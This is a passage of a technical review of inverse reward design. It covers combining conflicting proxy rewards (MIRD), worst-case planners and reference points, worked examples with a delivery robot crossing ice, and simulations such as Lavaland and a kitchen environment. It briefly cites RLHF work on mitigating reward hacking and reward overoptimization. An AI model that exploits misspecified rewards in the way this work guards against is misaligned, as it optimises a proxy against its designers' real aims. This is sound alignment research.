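However, mixing can produce behaviour that is suboptimal under both proxies. For example, one delivery proxy might give −1 per metre driven and −2 per metre of gravel, and another −0.1 and −0.2. The second is the first divided by ten, so they rank routes identically at every site, and at the business park both favour the paved route. But a mixed reward with −1 for distance and −0.2 for gravel scores −44 on the gravel shortcut and −60 on the paved route, so the robot takes the shortcut. Designers who use MIRD-IF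 should at least put the proxies on a common scale first, for example by fixing the weight on distance. The number of mixed rewards is also a problem, since twenty disputed features give about a million.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare the two versions of MIRD with five baselines that work directly on the written weights.

The additive method uses the single reward $\tilde w_1+\alpha\tilde w_2$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance. The Gaussian method treats each proxy as the true weights plus noise and multiplies the likelihoods. With unit noise and a flat prior, its posterior is centred halfway between the proxies and has a variance of 0.5 for every weight, however far apart the proxies are. For gravel weights of −20 and −0.1, each proxy lies 14 standard deviations from the centre, so the Gaussian method is a form of the product rule and has the same false confidence.

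Another baseline, "CC-in", draws random weighted averages of the two proxies. It is informative in the medium sense, because a policy that is best under two rewards is also best under any weighted average of them. The four-state example shows that it isn't informative in the strong sense. "CC-mixed" (a plainer name than the paper's) draws random weighted averages of all the mixed rewards. The last baseline, "uniform points", gives the mixed rewards equal probability and all other rewards zero probability.

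| Method | Strongest version of informativeness met | Includes mixed rewards | Includes intermediate trade-offs | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Medium | No | No | No |
| Gaussian | None | Yes | Yes | No |
| CC-in | Medium | No | No | Roughly |
| CC-mixed | Weak | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Uniform points | Weak | Yes | No | Yes |
| MIRD | Strong | No | No | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Weak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

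A method gets a "yes" for inclusion if it assigns the reward any probability above zero, so the Gaussian method gets two. A reward 14 standard deviations from the mean meets this criterion, but its probability is too small to affect a planner's decisions.

No method both covers mixed rewards and satisfies the strong version of informativeness, and the four-state example proves that none can. One of its mixed rewards is $[1,1,0]$, which leads to state 4. A method breaks the strong version if it includes this reward, and fails to cover the mixed rewards if it doesn't. The same two proxies can therefore require opposite behaviour, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues also find in their simulated kitchen. Which failure is worse depends on whether one trusts the designer's tuned behaviour or the individual weights. They recommend MIRD when the robot has to make progress on the task, and MIRD-IF when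 it matters more to keep the true reward in the distribution.

When a designer has tuned the proxies by watching the robot, trusting the robot's behaviour seems the better choice, and IRD makes the same assumption. This favours plain MIRD, at least in the environment where she watched.

### A spread of behaviours can hide strange weights

Elsewhere, MIRD can infer a reward that favors higher prices and longer flights, as the flight example shows. With an even mix, it simulates bookings that average \$5 and 5 hours, half on the cheapest flight and half on the fastest. To reproduce that average, the fitted reward has to rank both extremes above the two flights in the middle. Dollars plus hours total 10 for each extreme flight but only 7 and 8 for the middle two, so the fit makes both weights positive. With $k=1$, they are roughly +2.3 per dollar and per hour.

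On the original route, Theorem 2 holds and an assistant with this reward behaves acceptably, tossing a coin between the two flights that the proxies chose. On another route it would look for slow, expensive flights, because both signs in the reward are wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose example this is, acknowledge that MIRD misses intermediate trade-offs when the proxies conflict on more than one feature. They also say that a reward for use in a new environment must do more than produce correct behaviour in the old one.

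MIRD also discards the uncertainty about features that the environment didn't contain. Its third step keeps only the best reward for each set of paths. When no path crosses ice, the paths don't affect the fitted ice weight, and a prior centred on zero sets it to zero in every sample. The posterior then puts all its probability on an ice weight of zero, whereas ordinary IRD leaves the ice weight at its prior. Drawing a reward from the full posterior given the paths, instead of taking the best one, would restore this uncertainty, but Theorem 1 would then hold only approximately.

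The baselines that work on written weights do the opposite. If one engineer wrote zero for ice and another thought of winter and wrote −1,000, uniform points gives each number a probability of one half, so it keeps the second engineer's foresight, which IRD discards. But if both engineers forgot about ice and wrote zero, uniform points gives zero a probability of one.

### Applying MIRD to proxies from different environments

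As published, MIRD takes two rewards that are linear in known features and simulates paths for both in one shared environment with enumerable states and known dynamics. The limit of two proxies is the easiest restriction to lift, since a Dirichlet distribution can divide the paths among any number of proxies. Choosing which environment to simulate them in is harder.

One could run every proxy at a single training site. Take the gravel proxies −2 and −0.1 at the business park, with the weight on distance fixed at −1 and $k=1$. The second proxy sends the robot down the shortcut, which the engineer never approved there, so this already takes the proxy outside the place where IRD trusts it. If a share $b$ of the paths is paved, the fitted gravel weight is very nearly

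$$-1-\tfrac{1}{20}\ln\frac{b}{1-b}.$$

For shares between 10% and 90%, this runs only from −0.89 to −1.11, because the planner mixes the routes only when it is nearly indifferent between them, which happens near −1. At a new site with a 10-metre detour round 20 metres of gravel, more than 99% of the samples would make the planner take the detour, given enough simulated paths. The proxy −0.1 would make it cross the gravel. So a distribution that gives a wide range of behaviour at one site can give almost the same behaviour across all its samples at the next.

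Alternatively, each proxy could run at its own site, with one reward fitted to all the paths. This satisfies IRD's assumption, but neither theorem holds. The fit maximises $b$ times one site's log-likelihood plus $1-b$ times the other's, so the fitted reward is the peak of a logarithmic pool with random weights. For the business park and the third site, the fitted gravel weights cluster near −1 when $b$ is above one half and near −0.25 when it is below. This is better than the product rule's compromise between those values, but the resulting behaviour is still strange. At $b=0.7$, the demonstrations have gravel only at the third site. A robot using the fitted reward matches the total amount of gravel by driving over it 43% of the time at the business park and almost never at the third site.

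The remaining choice is to simulate at the new site, where the robot is about to act. The mixture then covers the behaviours that matter, and Theorem 2 applies there. But the raw proxies all give ice a weight of zero by accident, so every simulated path ignores it. A designer could instead compute an IRD posterior for each training site, draw rewards from those posteriors, and simulate them at the new site. The weight on ice would then stay uncertain. However, Theorem 2 would bound the result by the worst of the drawn rewards, and some of those could be much worse than any proxy.

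MIRD is also harder to use in larger environments, because every sample from its posterior requires a full run of inverse reinforcement learning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this could take too much computation with neural networks, and suggest modelling the posterior with a Bayesian neural network.

### Later methods that use disagreement

*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) also starts from several conflicting rewards, learned from different experts' demonstrations. It keeps a distribution over the weights for adding those rewards together, and narrows it by asking a person to choose between pairs of paths. Between questions, the agent trains on the average weights. In a small simulated rescue task, 10 questions produced a reasonable balance between the goals, and 25 produced a close match to the person's preferences.

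Peschl and colleagues prove that, for fixed weights, the MORAL agent's behaviour minimises a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences from the experts' path distributions. When the dynamics are deterministic, minimising the divergences in that direction gives a logarithmic pool of the experts' behaviours, whereas MIRD's simulated paths are a linear pool. In the four-state example, equal weights would send the MORAL agent to state 4, and a person who cares about the doorstep would have to steer it away by answering questions. MORAL can also find compromises that MIRD excludes, such as the \$2 flight.

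*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) uses disagreement more directly. Its method trains several networks to estimate the value of each action, collects several human ratings of the reward, and lowers an action's score when the estimates or the ratings differ. The method assumes that some function of this uncertainty bounds the error in the reward. The delivery robot's summer proxies violate that assumption for ice because they all give it a weight of zero.

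## A calculated example with two conflicting proxies and an unfamiliar terrain

When two proxies conflict, a robot's behaviour depends on how it combines them and how it plans with the result. The example below is invented and small enough to work by hand. It compares the product rule, a reliability variable and an average of posteriors, first on terrain the engineer has seen and then on ice.

### Two sites that disagree

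A delivery robot may meet gravel, grass and ice. The true weight of each is −1, 0 or 1, and all 27 combinations have equal prior probability. Two training sites each offer two routes of equal length, one over a unit of gravel and the other over a unit of grass. Neither site has ice. At the first site the engineer writes proxy A, which sends the robot over the gravel, and at the second she writes proxy B, which sends it over the grass. Designer rationality is $\beta=3$.

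Let $g$ and $s$ be the true weights of gravel and grass, and let $d=g-s$. If half the proxies she could write for a site lead to each route, the IRD likelihood of getting one that leads to gravel is

$$\frac{e^{3g}}{e^{3g}+e^{3s}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-3d}},$$

which is the logistic function of $3d$. For grass it is the logistic function of $-3d$. Only the difference between the weights matters, so the nine pairs of gravel and grass weights fall into five groups. The last column of the table assumes that each proxy has a 20% chance of being uninformative, meaning that the engineer picked the route by tossing a coin. The likelihood of A is then $0.8$ times the logistic term plus $0.1$, and likewise for B.

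| $d$ | Pairs of weights | Likelihood of A | Likelihood of B | Product | Product with reliability variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | 0.002 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.092 |
| −1 | 2 | 0.047 | 0.953 | 0.0452 | 0.119 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.2500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 0.0452 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.0025 | 0.092 |

Under the product rule, the probability that gravel and grass have equal weights is

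$$P(\text{equal})=\frac{3(0.2500)}{3(0.2500)+4(0.0452)+2(0.0025)}\approx 0.80 .$$

The remaining 0.20 divides evenly between "gravel is better" and "grass is better". The same calculation with the last column gives 0.53 to equal weights and 0.23 to each of the other two. Proxy A alone gives 0.33 to equal weights, 0.65 to gravel and 0.02 to grass. Proxy B alone swaps the gravel and grass values, so averaging the two posteriors gives one third to each hypothesis.

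| Rule | Equal | Gravel better | Grass better | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, $\beta=3$ | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product, $\beta=6$ | 0.99 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.007 |
| Reliability variable, $\beta=3$ | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Average of posteriors, $\beta=3$ | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

### Why the product rule concludes that she doesn't care

If the engineer cares about the choice, she must have made a serious mistake at one of the two sites, whereas an indifferent engineer would choose differently at the two sites half the time without any mistake. The product rule therefore favours indifference. Raising $\beta$, which means assuming she is more careful, makes mistakes less plausible but leaves an indifferent engineer's choices at fifty-fifty, so $P(\text{equal})$ climbs from 0.80 to 0.99. With the reliability variable, $P(\text{equal})$ never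 rises above 0.58, because a wrong route can be explained as a random choice however careful she is the rest of the time.

The designer might really be indifferent, in which case the product rule is right. But even the best candidate reward gives the pair of proxies a probability of 0.25, the same as random choice would, so the evidence doesn't suggest a designer with a consistent aim.

The choice of rule can affect whether the robot asks the engineer for help. Suppose a third site offers the same two routes and the engineer can tell the robot truthfully which is better. Without her answer, the robot has no reason to prefer either and picks the worse one half the time. Her answer is therefore worth half the average size of $d$, which is the last column of the table. If interrupting her carries a penalty of 0.2, the robots that use the reliability variable or the average ask her, and the robot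 that uses the product rule doesn't. At $\beta=6$, the product-rule robot would ask only if it expected to face at least 31 such sites.

Other ways of choosing questions have the same problem. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, Liampas (2023) picks the question whose answer is expected to reduce the entropy of the belief the most. If the engineer answers "gravel or grass?" with the same $\beta=3$, her answer carries 0.15 bits of information under the product rule, 0.37 with the reliability variable and 0.54 under the average. The conflict between the proxies is the best reason to ask this question, but the product rule gives it a lower priority.

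Averaging keeps the robot's beliefs open, but the robot learns less from the proxies. Here the average equals the prior, so the robot has learned nothing from the engineer's two days of work. If both proxies had led to gravel, the product rule would have given "gravel is better" a probability of 79% and the reliability variable 74%, but the average would have given only the 65% that one proxy gives. Averaging also prevents the robot from learning that the engineer really is indifferent. With four proxies, two leading each way, the product rule gives equal weights a probability of 96% and the reliability variable gives 72%, but the average stays at one third.

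### A shortcut over ice

The next site has a paved path, which scores zero, and a shortcut that gains 0.2 from less driving but crosses one unit of ice. If the true ice weight is $i$, the shortcut scores $0.2+i$.

No training route crossed ice, so under all three rules $i$ is still −1, 0 or 1 with probability one third each. The robot's decision now depends on its planner.

A mean planner maximises expected reward. The average ice weight is zero, so the shortcut scores 0.2 and the robot crosses the ice, as it would even if the shortcut saved only a thousandth of a unit.

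A worst-case planner scores the shortcut at $0.2-1=-0.8$ and stays on the pavement. It does so even if ice is good, in which case it misses a gain of 1.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their own planner has this limitation and would also avoid a giant pot of gold if the training sites had none.

| True ice weight | Reward lost by crossing | Reward lost by refusing |
|---|---|---|
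| −1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.47 |

If the prior is right, the worst-case planner gets less reward on average than the mean planner, which by definition maximizes expected reward. The argument for the worst-case planner is that designers know little about terrain they forgot to consider, so the prior may badly understate the harm. If the three possible ice weights were −10, 0 and 1, the mean planner would also avoid the ice.

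A true answer about ice is worth 0.27 to the mean planner and 0.47 to the worst-case planner, under any of the three rules. Either planner would ask about ice if asking reduced its reward by 0.2, including the product-rule robot that wouldn't ask about gravel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be key to using the posterior well.

### Between the mean and the worst case

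The two planners are the ends of a scale. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, work out the scale for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against a reward learned from people's judgements. They replace an uncertain reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r=-\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\tau}\big].$$

They write $\beta$ for $\tau$, but this $\beta$ is unrelated to designer rationality. The formula describes an adversary who can shift probability towards low rewards but incurs a penalty, scaled by $\tau$, for departing from the original belief. $\tilde r$ approaches the mean as $\tau$ becomes very large and the minimum as $\tau$ falls to zero. The robot refuses the ice shortcut if $\tau$ is below about 1.6 and takes it otherwise.

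Another common rule subtracts a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance from the mean. Hahami and colleagues show that this matches their formula exactly when the uncertainty is Gaussian and $\lambda=1/(2\tau)$. The variance of the ice weight is $2/3$, so the robot crosses if $\lambda$ is below 0.3. But three discrete values are far from Gaussian, and with a small $\tau$ the rule subtracts too much. At $\tau=0.2$ the shortcut scores −1.47, although no candidate reward puts it below −0.8.

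Some pessimism has theoretical support. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) construct a problem with four actions in which a planner that optimizes the single best-fitting reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it learns from. If the planner instead optimizes for the worst case over a confidence region, its loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons. Their result depends on the data covering the good actions reasonably well, but the training sites don't cover ice at all.

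### Ice weights that nobody thought about

One could skip inference and add the two proxies, as in the additive baseline of Krasheninnikov and colleagues. Suppose the engineer wrote weights of 1, 0 and 0 for gravel, grass and ice in proxy A, and 0, 1 and 0 in proxy B. The summed weights are 1, 1 and 0. The driving saved counts twice, once in each proxy, so the shortcut scores 0.4 and the robot takes it.

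Suppose proxy A had an ice weight of −1, left over from an old configuration file. The shortcut would then score −0.6, and the robot would avoid it. If the leftover weight were +1, the shortcut would score 1.4, and the robot would take long detours to reach ice. All three versions of proxy A send the robot along the same gravel route at the first site, so the three rules above give the same posterior for each. Adding the proxies instead lets the ice weight decide whether the robot drives onto the ice, even though that weight never affected anything the engineer saw.

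MIRD has a similar weakness if it runs at the new site. Both proxies give ice a weight of zero, so the paths simulated from each take the shortcut equally often, and by Theorem 1 every reward in the posterior leads to the same amount of ice. In this example, given enough simulated paths, the fitted ice weight is zero in every sample, which leaves no uncertainty about ice for a cautious planner to act on. The worst case over the samples is therefore $0.2$, and even a worst-case planner crosses. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this property causes trouble when both rewards agree on something undesirable, but here the agreement is accidental and doesn't reflect the engineer's judgment about ice.

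No simulated path at a training site crosses ice, so the behaviour the proxies produce there gives no evidence about the ice weight. The ice weight therefore stays at its prior, provided that MIRD draws at random among the rewards that fit equally well instead of always keeping the one with the smallest weights.

### Two ways of taking the minimum

The worst case for a single stretch of ice is easy to define. For a longer path, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two versions, both of which use a set $W$ of weights sampled from the posterior. The first looks for the path with the best total under its least favourable weights:

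$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\min_{w\in W}\;w^\top\phi(\xi).$$

The second takes the minimum separately at every step:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\sum_{s_t\in\xi}\;\min_{w\in W}\;w^\top\phi(s_t).$$

The step minimum is more pessimistic than the path minimum, since a different reward can be the worst at each step. Suppose $W$ contains only two rewards, one with gravel at 1 and grass at −1 and the other with the signs reversed. A route over half a unit of each terrain scores zero under both rewards, so its path minimum is zero. Its step minimum is −1, because both terrains are scored at −1, which no single reward in $W$ allows. A route over one unit of a single terrain scores −1 under either minimum. A robot that uses the path minimum therefore hedges between the conflicting proxies by dividing its route, but dividing the route does not improve the step minimum.

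The step minimum gives each state one fixed number, which any ordinary planner can use, while the path minimum needs a special method such as linear programming. The step minimum also needs fewer samples. With ten samples from the prior, there is a 98% chance that at least one has ice at −1, but only a 31% chance that at least one has gravel, grass and ice all at −1. The path minimum needs a sample with all three at −1 to find the worst case for a route that crosses all three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the step minimum did better in their tests because it needs fewer samples.

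Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) face the same choice with language models in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*. They look for the single set of reward weights that is worst for the whole policy, and prove that this is less pessimistic than penalising each response for its own uncertainty.

### Rewards need a reference point

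Both formulas have a serious flaw, which hasn't appeared so far because the robot could take the paved path, which scores zero under every reward. Suppose the next site has no pavement. The robot must cross a unit of gravel, grass or ice, and the ice route still saves 0.2. Under the average of posteriors, all 27 combinations remain possible, so the worst case is −1 for gravel or grass and −0.8 for ice. The cautious robot therefore drives onto the ice, because that route has the best worst case.

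This happens because the proxies provide information only about the difference between gravel and grass. Proxy A led the robot to choose gravel, but given that proxy alone, there is still an 11% chance that gravel and grass both have weight −1. A worst-case planner therefore gives gravel the same lowest weight as a terrain the engineer has never considered, even though she watched the robot cross gravel and approved. The planner needs to account for how much worse a route could be than some alternative, but the formulas don't make that comparison.

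Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with two actions. Subtracting the second action's features from both makes the second score zero under every reward, so the robot picks it unless the first is better under every reward in the set. Subtracting the first action's features instead favours the first in the same way. Neither change affects the posterior or a planner that maximises mean reward, because it adds the same amount to both options. A feature's zero point is usually an arbitrary programming choice, so it shouldn't determine which action the robot picks.

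Their remedy is to subtract a reference value $c_w$ for each reward before taking the minimum:

$$\xi^*=\arg\max_\xi\;\min_{w\in W}\;\big(w^\top\phi(\xi)-c_w\big).$$

*Inverse Reward Design* considers three references. The first is the initial state, with which an unsure robot tends to stay where it is. The second is the average features of the training behaviour, with which it tends to repeat what it did in training. The third is the logarithm of $\sum_\xi \exp(w^\top\phi(\xi))$, a measure of how much reward is available overall. Subtracting it from a path's reward gives the path's log-probability for a noisy planner with reward $w$. The three references give very different answers at the site without pavement.

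| Reference | Worst case, gravel | Worst case, grass | Worst case, ice | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state (all features zero) | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | Ice |
| Training behaviour under A (gravel) | 0 | −2 | −1.8 | Gravel |
| Training behaviour under B (grass) | −2 | 0 | −1.8 | Grass |
| Average of the two training behaviours | −1 | −1 | −1.8 | Gravel or grass |
| Total reward on offer | −2.86 | −2.86 | −2.57 | Ice |

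In the first row, the robot can't stay put because it has to make the delivery. Only the training references keep it off the ice, because they compare an unknown terrain with terrain the engineer approved. The last reference fails because all three weights are equally uncertain after averaging, so the saving of 0.2 leads the robot to choose the ice.

With one proxy, there is one training behaviour to use as the reference. With two conflicting proxies there are two, and choosing one resolves the conflict without any evidence, because the robot follows A if A's behaviour is the reference. The average of the two behaviours is neutral here and seems the better default. It also suits a robot that can ask questions, since a tie between gravel and grass, with a large possible loss on each side, is a good time to ask.

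### Reference points in later methods

Researchers have repeatedly made the same correction. Zhu and colleagues subtract a reference vector $v$ from the features before taking the worst case, and explain why with two actions whose features are $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Both actions have the same amount of the first feature, so comparing them gives no information about its weight. The uncertainty about the first action's reward can therefore be arbitrarily large, while the uncertainty about its advantage over the second stays bounded. As a rule of thumb, they use the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. For the two training sites, this produces a tie because each route occurs once.

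In RLHF the reference is usually a set of responses instead of a place. Zhang and colleagues subtract the reward of acceptable reference responses, which keeps their method from becoming too pessimistic as long as those responses are reasonably good. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) scores each policy relative to a fixed reference policy, because the preferences used for training depend only on differences between rewards. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several models on separate parts of the data. It shifts each model's implied reward to average zero over responses in the other parts before taking the minimum across models. Without the shift, a model whose rewards all happened to be low would set the minimum everywhere.

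A human demonstrator can serve as the reference too. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) uses the term "baseline regret" for the difference between the robot's return and the demonstrator's return, and optimises the average of this difference over the worst part of the reward distribution. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) describes how the resulting agent copies the demonstrator where the weights are uncertain and tries to do better where they are well known. A delivery robot with this objective would stay off the ice if its demonstrator did, and would still improve on the demonstrator's route over terrain it understood.

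## Simulations with a known true reward

In a simulation, a researcher can choose the true reward, hide it from the robot, and measure how much reward the robot loses by acting on its inference. Researchers can't measure this loss with a human designer, because they can't look up the designer's true reward. Published simulations cover unfamiliar terrain, questions to the designer, conflicting proxies and the choice of training environments. Most of their simulated designers make only the kind of mistake included in the robot's model, so the results are limited as evidence about real designers.

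### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland, where a robot crosses dirt, grass and lava to reach a target. It should get there quickly, keep off the grass and avoid the lava. The training maps are 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps are 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the fraction of runs in which the robot entered a lava cell. If the lava cells were scattered independently, a robot that ignored lava would enter it in about 40% of runs on a ten-cell path. Cells of the same terrain tend to be clumped together in the actual maps, which would lower that figure.

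The task has four versions. In the side-effect version, the robot has a feature for each terrain, including lava, but the designer's weight on lava is arbitrary because the training map has none. The broken-sensor version has six features, three from each of two sensors. The sensors always agree in training, but on the test map one reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. Training doesn't determine how the weight divides between the sensors, so only a cell that both identify as the target has a dependable score. A worst-case planner therefore heads for such a cell.

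In the other two versions, the robot receives 50 noisy numbers for each cell instead of terrain features. The distribution of these numbers depends on the terrain. In the raw-observation version, the proxy is a linear regression fitted to 1,000 examples of target, dirt and grass, with rewards of 1, 0.1 and −0.2. In the classifier version, a program first labels each cell as one of those three terrains, and the reward depends on the label. The program has no label for lava, so it mislabels lava cells as one of the three.

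IRD with a worst-case planner kept the robot off lava much better than following the proxy literally did. The paper plots the rates as bars without printing the numbers, on an axis labelled up to 40% for the two versions with terrain features and 80% for the two without. The raw-observation results were close to those for the versions with terrain features, although the robot had not been given lava as a category. Many weightings of the 50 numbers fit the training behaviour equally well but give lava different rewards, so its worst-case reward is low. The classifier version was much harder for every method. On a map with several lava cells, the classifier has a good chance of mistaking one of them for the target, and a robot following the proxy literally then drives towards it. IRD also does worse here because it plans on the labels, which are a non-linear function of the observations.

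The experiment changes two things at once, since the literal robot uses neither IRD nor a cautious planner. It doesn't test a robot that runs IRD and then maximises average reward. Such a robot could drive through lava in the side-effect version, just as the mean planner crossed the ice, so the cautious planner accounts for much of the improvement. The score also counts only lava, so a robot that never left its starting cell would get a perfect score.

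In the story, Alice writes a proxy that works well in training, but in the two versions with terrain features Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy uniformly at random, so it carries no information about what she wants. Those versions are a useful test of whether the robot recognises what it could not have learned in training, but they don't test whether it can recover Alice's preferences about dirt and grass.

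### The planner that did best

Before the main experiment, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared every combination of settings for their worst-case planners on the side-effect and broken-sensor versions. Taking the minimum separately at every step, instead of once for the whole path, made the largest difference and was much more robust. Subtracting the average features of the training behaviour as a reference point also worked better than using the initial state or the total reward on offer.

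They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps. Even with some lava on the map, the robot can usually find a route much like one it could have taken in training. They expect the best reference to depend on the situation, which seems right because a robot that arrives at a site with no familiar terrain has nothing to imitate. They also chose the planner using the same kind of maps as in the main results, so those results may somewhat overstate how well it works.

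Liampas later compared cautious planners on a similar grid and found that a different method worked best. It scored each state by its mean reward minus the variance, with a coefficient of 1 on the variance. This did better than using a coefficient of 100 or taking the worst of 10 or 100 sampled rewards. The very cautious planners tended to stay near the start because almost everything else was uncertain, a problem Liampas calls "blindness to success". Lavaland's score couldn't have revealed this problem because it doesn't penalize staying put.

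### Asking about options the designer would reject

Caution helps a robot avoid mistakes when it is uncertain about the true reward, but doesn't teach it more about that reward. Mindermann and colleagues studied how a robot can learn more from the same training environment by asking questions. In their plane-ticket example, a robot using ordinary IRD learns that the \$7 nonstop flight Alice approved is the best one available, but learns nothing about how the other flights rank.

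Their method, active inverse reward design, gives Alice a small set of reward functions, and she picks the one that would do best in training. In one query, she chooses between two rewards that ignore stops. One leads to a \$6 overnight flight and the other to an \$8 daytime flight. Alice wants neither, but she prefers the \$8 flight, so the assistant learns that she would pay to avoid flying overnight, which it could not have learned from her favourite flight.

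Small queries can reveal much more than a single choice from the full set of proxies. If Alice is perfectly rational and picks the best of ten proxies, there are ten possible answers. Pairwise questions can eventually rank all ten, and there are more than 3.6 million possible rankings. Small queries also reduce the computation needed for inference, because the likelihood's normalising constant sums over only a few proxies.

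The robot chooses the query with the largest *expected information gain*, the same expected fall in entropy that Liampas later used to pick questions. Mindermann and colleagues write this as

$$\mathcal H[\text{answer}]-\mathbb E_{r^*}\,\mathcal H[\text{answer}\mid r^*].$$

The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second removes uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the true reward $r^*$, such as when Alice chooses between two equally good options. Without this term, the robot would waste queries on questions she would answer at random.

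The researchers ran 20 queries per experiment in two settings. In the flight setting, each environment had 100 flights with 20 random features. In the navigation setting, the robot moved around a ten-by-ten grid with walls and 20 hot or cold objects that it should approach or avoid. After each query, the robot planned with its average reward in 100 unseen environments, and the researchers measured its regret.

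A full IRD choice among all 10,000 proxies gave lower regret than a small query in the first round, because it quickly identified the best training behaviour. Randomly chosen small queries overtook it after as few as five rounds, even though the full choice was repeated every round. Choosing the queries by information gain helped further, and a method that needed little computation, building each query one reward at a time, did as well as a search over 10,000 random queries. The researchers also tried *feature queries*, in which Alice tunes one or a few weights while the others stay fixed. These worked best when the software optimised both which weights were free and the values of the fixed ones.

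The robot often recovered the true reward exactly, but the simulation made this easier by making the true reward one of a million randomly drawn candidates. Identifying it therefore takes about 20 bits of information. An answer to a five-option query provides at most 2.3 bits, so nine perfect answers could in principle be enough. Recovering twenty real-valued weights exactly would take far more information.

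One experiment deliberately gave the robot a wrong model. The robot assumed the true reward was linear, but it was quadratic, with hundreds of terms for interactions between features. The robot's belief became narrow, but its regret in new environments stayed high. Theory predicts this false confidence when a model is misspecified, and the belief itself showed no obvious sign of the problem. When the robot allowed for quadratic rewards, it did much better, even though every query still offered only linear ones.

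All of these queries concern one training environment. Mindermann and colleagues note that no query can reveal the weight of a feature missing from that environment.

### Keeping options open in a kitchen

In all these simulations, the evidence comes from one coherent reward. Krasheninnikov and colleagues built a small environment called Cooking to study the harder case in which two rewards conflict. Its robot can irreversibly turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or avocado toast.

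The robot uses the planner that Krasheninnikov and colleagues pair with MIRD. The planner scores an action as its long-run value minus $\lambda$ times its impact, which is the average loss to the rewards in the distribution compared with doing nothing. This is a version of *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli introduced in 2019. The version in Cooking subtracts impact only when the robot picks its next action, and it counts only losses as impact. The original method subtracts impact from the task reward throughout planning, so any plan with a large impact scores poorly from the start, and it counts gains as well as losses.

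Suppose there is one jar of flour, a wanted dish is worth 1, each step of delay reduces its value by 2%, and $\lambda=1$. If the robot's distribution is split evenly between wanting cake and toast, it makes dough, because dough rules out neither. Baking a cake would then have an average value of 0.5 and an impact of about 0.49, because it rules out toast. Its score of 0.01 is far below the 0.49 for waiting, so the robot stops after making the dough. If the distribution is split three ways between cake, toast and pasta, even making dough loses about as much value as it gains, so the robot leaves the flour alone.

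### When dough is the right answer

The main test uses two proxies, which weight cake, toast and pasta as $(3,0,1)$ and $(0,3,1)$. Each proxy on its own leads to cake or toast, never pasta. But taking the lower weight for both cake and toast gives the mixed reward $(0,0,1)$, under which only pasta is worth making.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues score this test by two criteria. The robot should preserve the flour if the distribution should include mixed rewards, and make dough if it should keep whatever the two proxies' behaviours have in common. The table also includes an easier test in which both inputs favour cake.

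| Method | Cake-or-toast test | Correct if mixed rewards matter | Correct if shared behaviour matters | Makes the cake that both inputs favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Makes dough, then a dish | No | Yes | Yes |
| CC-in | Makes dough | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD | Makes dough | No | Yes | Yes |
| MIRD-IF | Keeps flour | Yes | No | Yes |
| CC-mixed | Keeps flour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform points | Keeps flour | Yes | No | Yes |
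| Gaussian | Keeps flour | Yes | No | No |

The results held across all five random seeds, but the two middle columns were predictable from which rewards each method includes. The additive and CC-in methods pass the shared-behaviour test in this kitchen but fail the same requirement in the four-state example.

Cooking has no true reward. The researchers instead stipulate a desired behaviour for each test. Adding a true reward would allow the two requirements to be compared. Suppose that, one step from now, somebody will tell the robot what she wants. Keeping the flour delays a dish worth 3 by one step, while making dough risks losing pasta worth 1. With the 2% discount, keeping the flour is better if the probability that she wants pasta is above about 6%. Under Uniform points, that probability is 25%, and under MIRD it is practically zero. The choice depends on how often designers get individual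 weights wrong, but neither number is based on evidence about that.

In the easier test, one input gives cake a weight of 1. The other comes from an algorithm that infers preferences from the current state of the kitchen. The kitchen already contains a cake, presumably because somebody wanted one, so the algorithm gives cake a weight of about 0.1. The robot makes another cake under every method except the Gaussian one. That method's distribution for the cake weight has a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of 0.71, which leaves a 22% chance that the person dislikes cake. The robot doesn't make another cake, so that it can still satisfy that dislike if it exists. The distribution is wide because of a fixed noise setting, not because the inputs disagree about whether cake is good, so a wide distribution is not always sensible.

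### An imbalance between the proxies

Another test covers the case where one proxy has much larger weights than the other. One proxy gives toast a weight of 1, and the other gives cake a smaller weight. The researchers vary the cake weight between 0.01 and 0.7 and $\lambda$ between 0.01 and 5. The robot should make dough and then stop.

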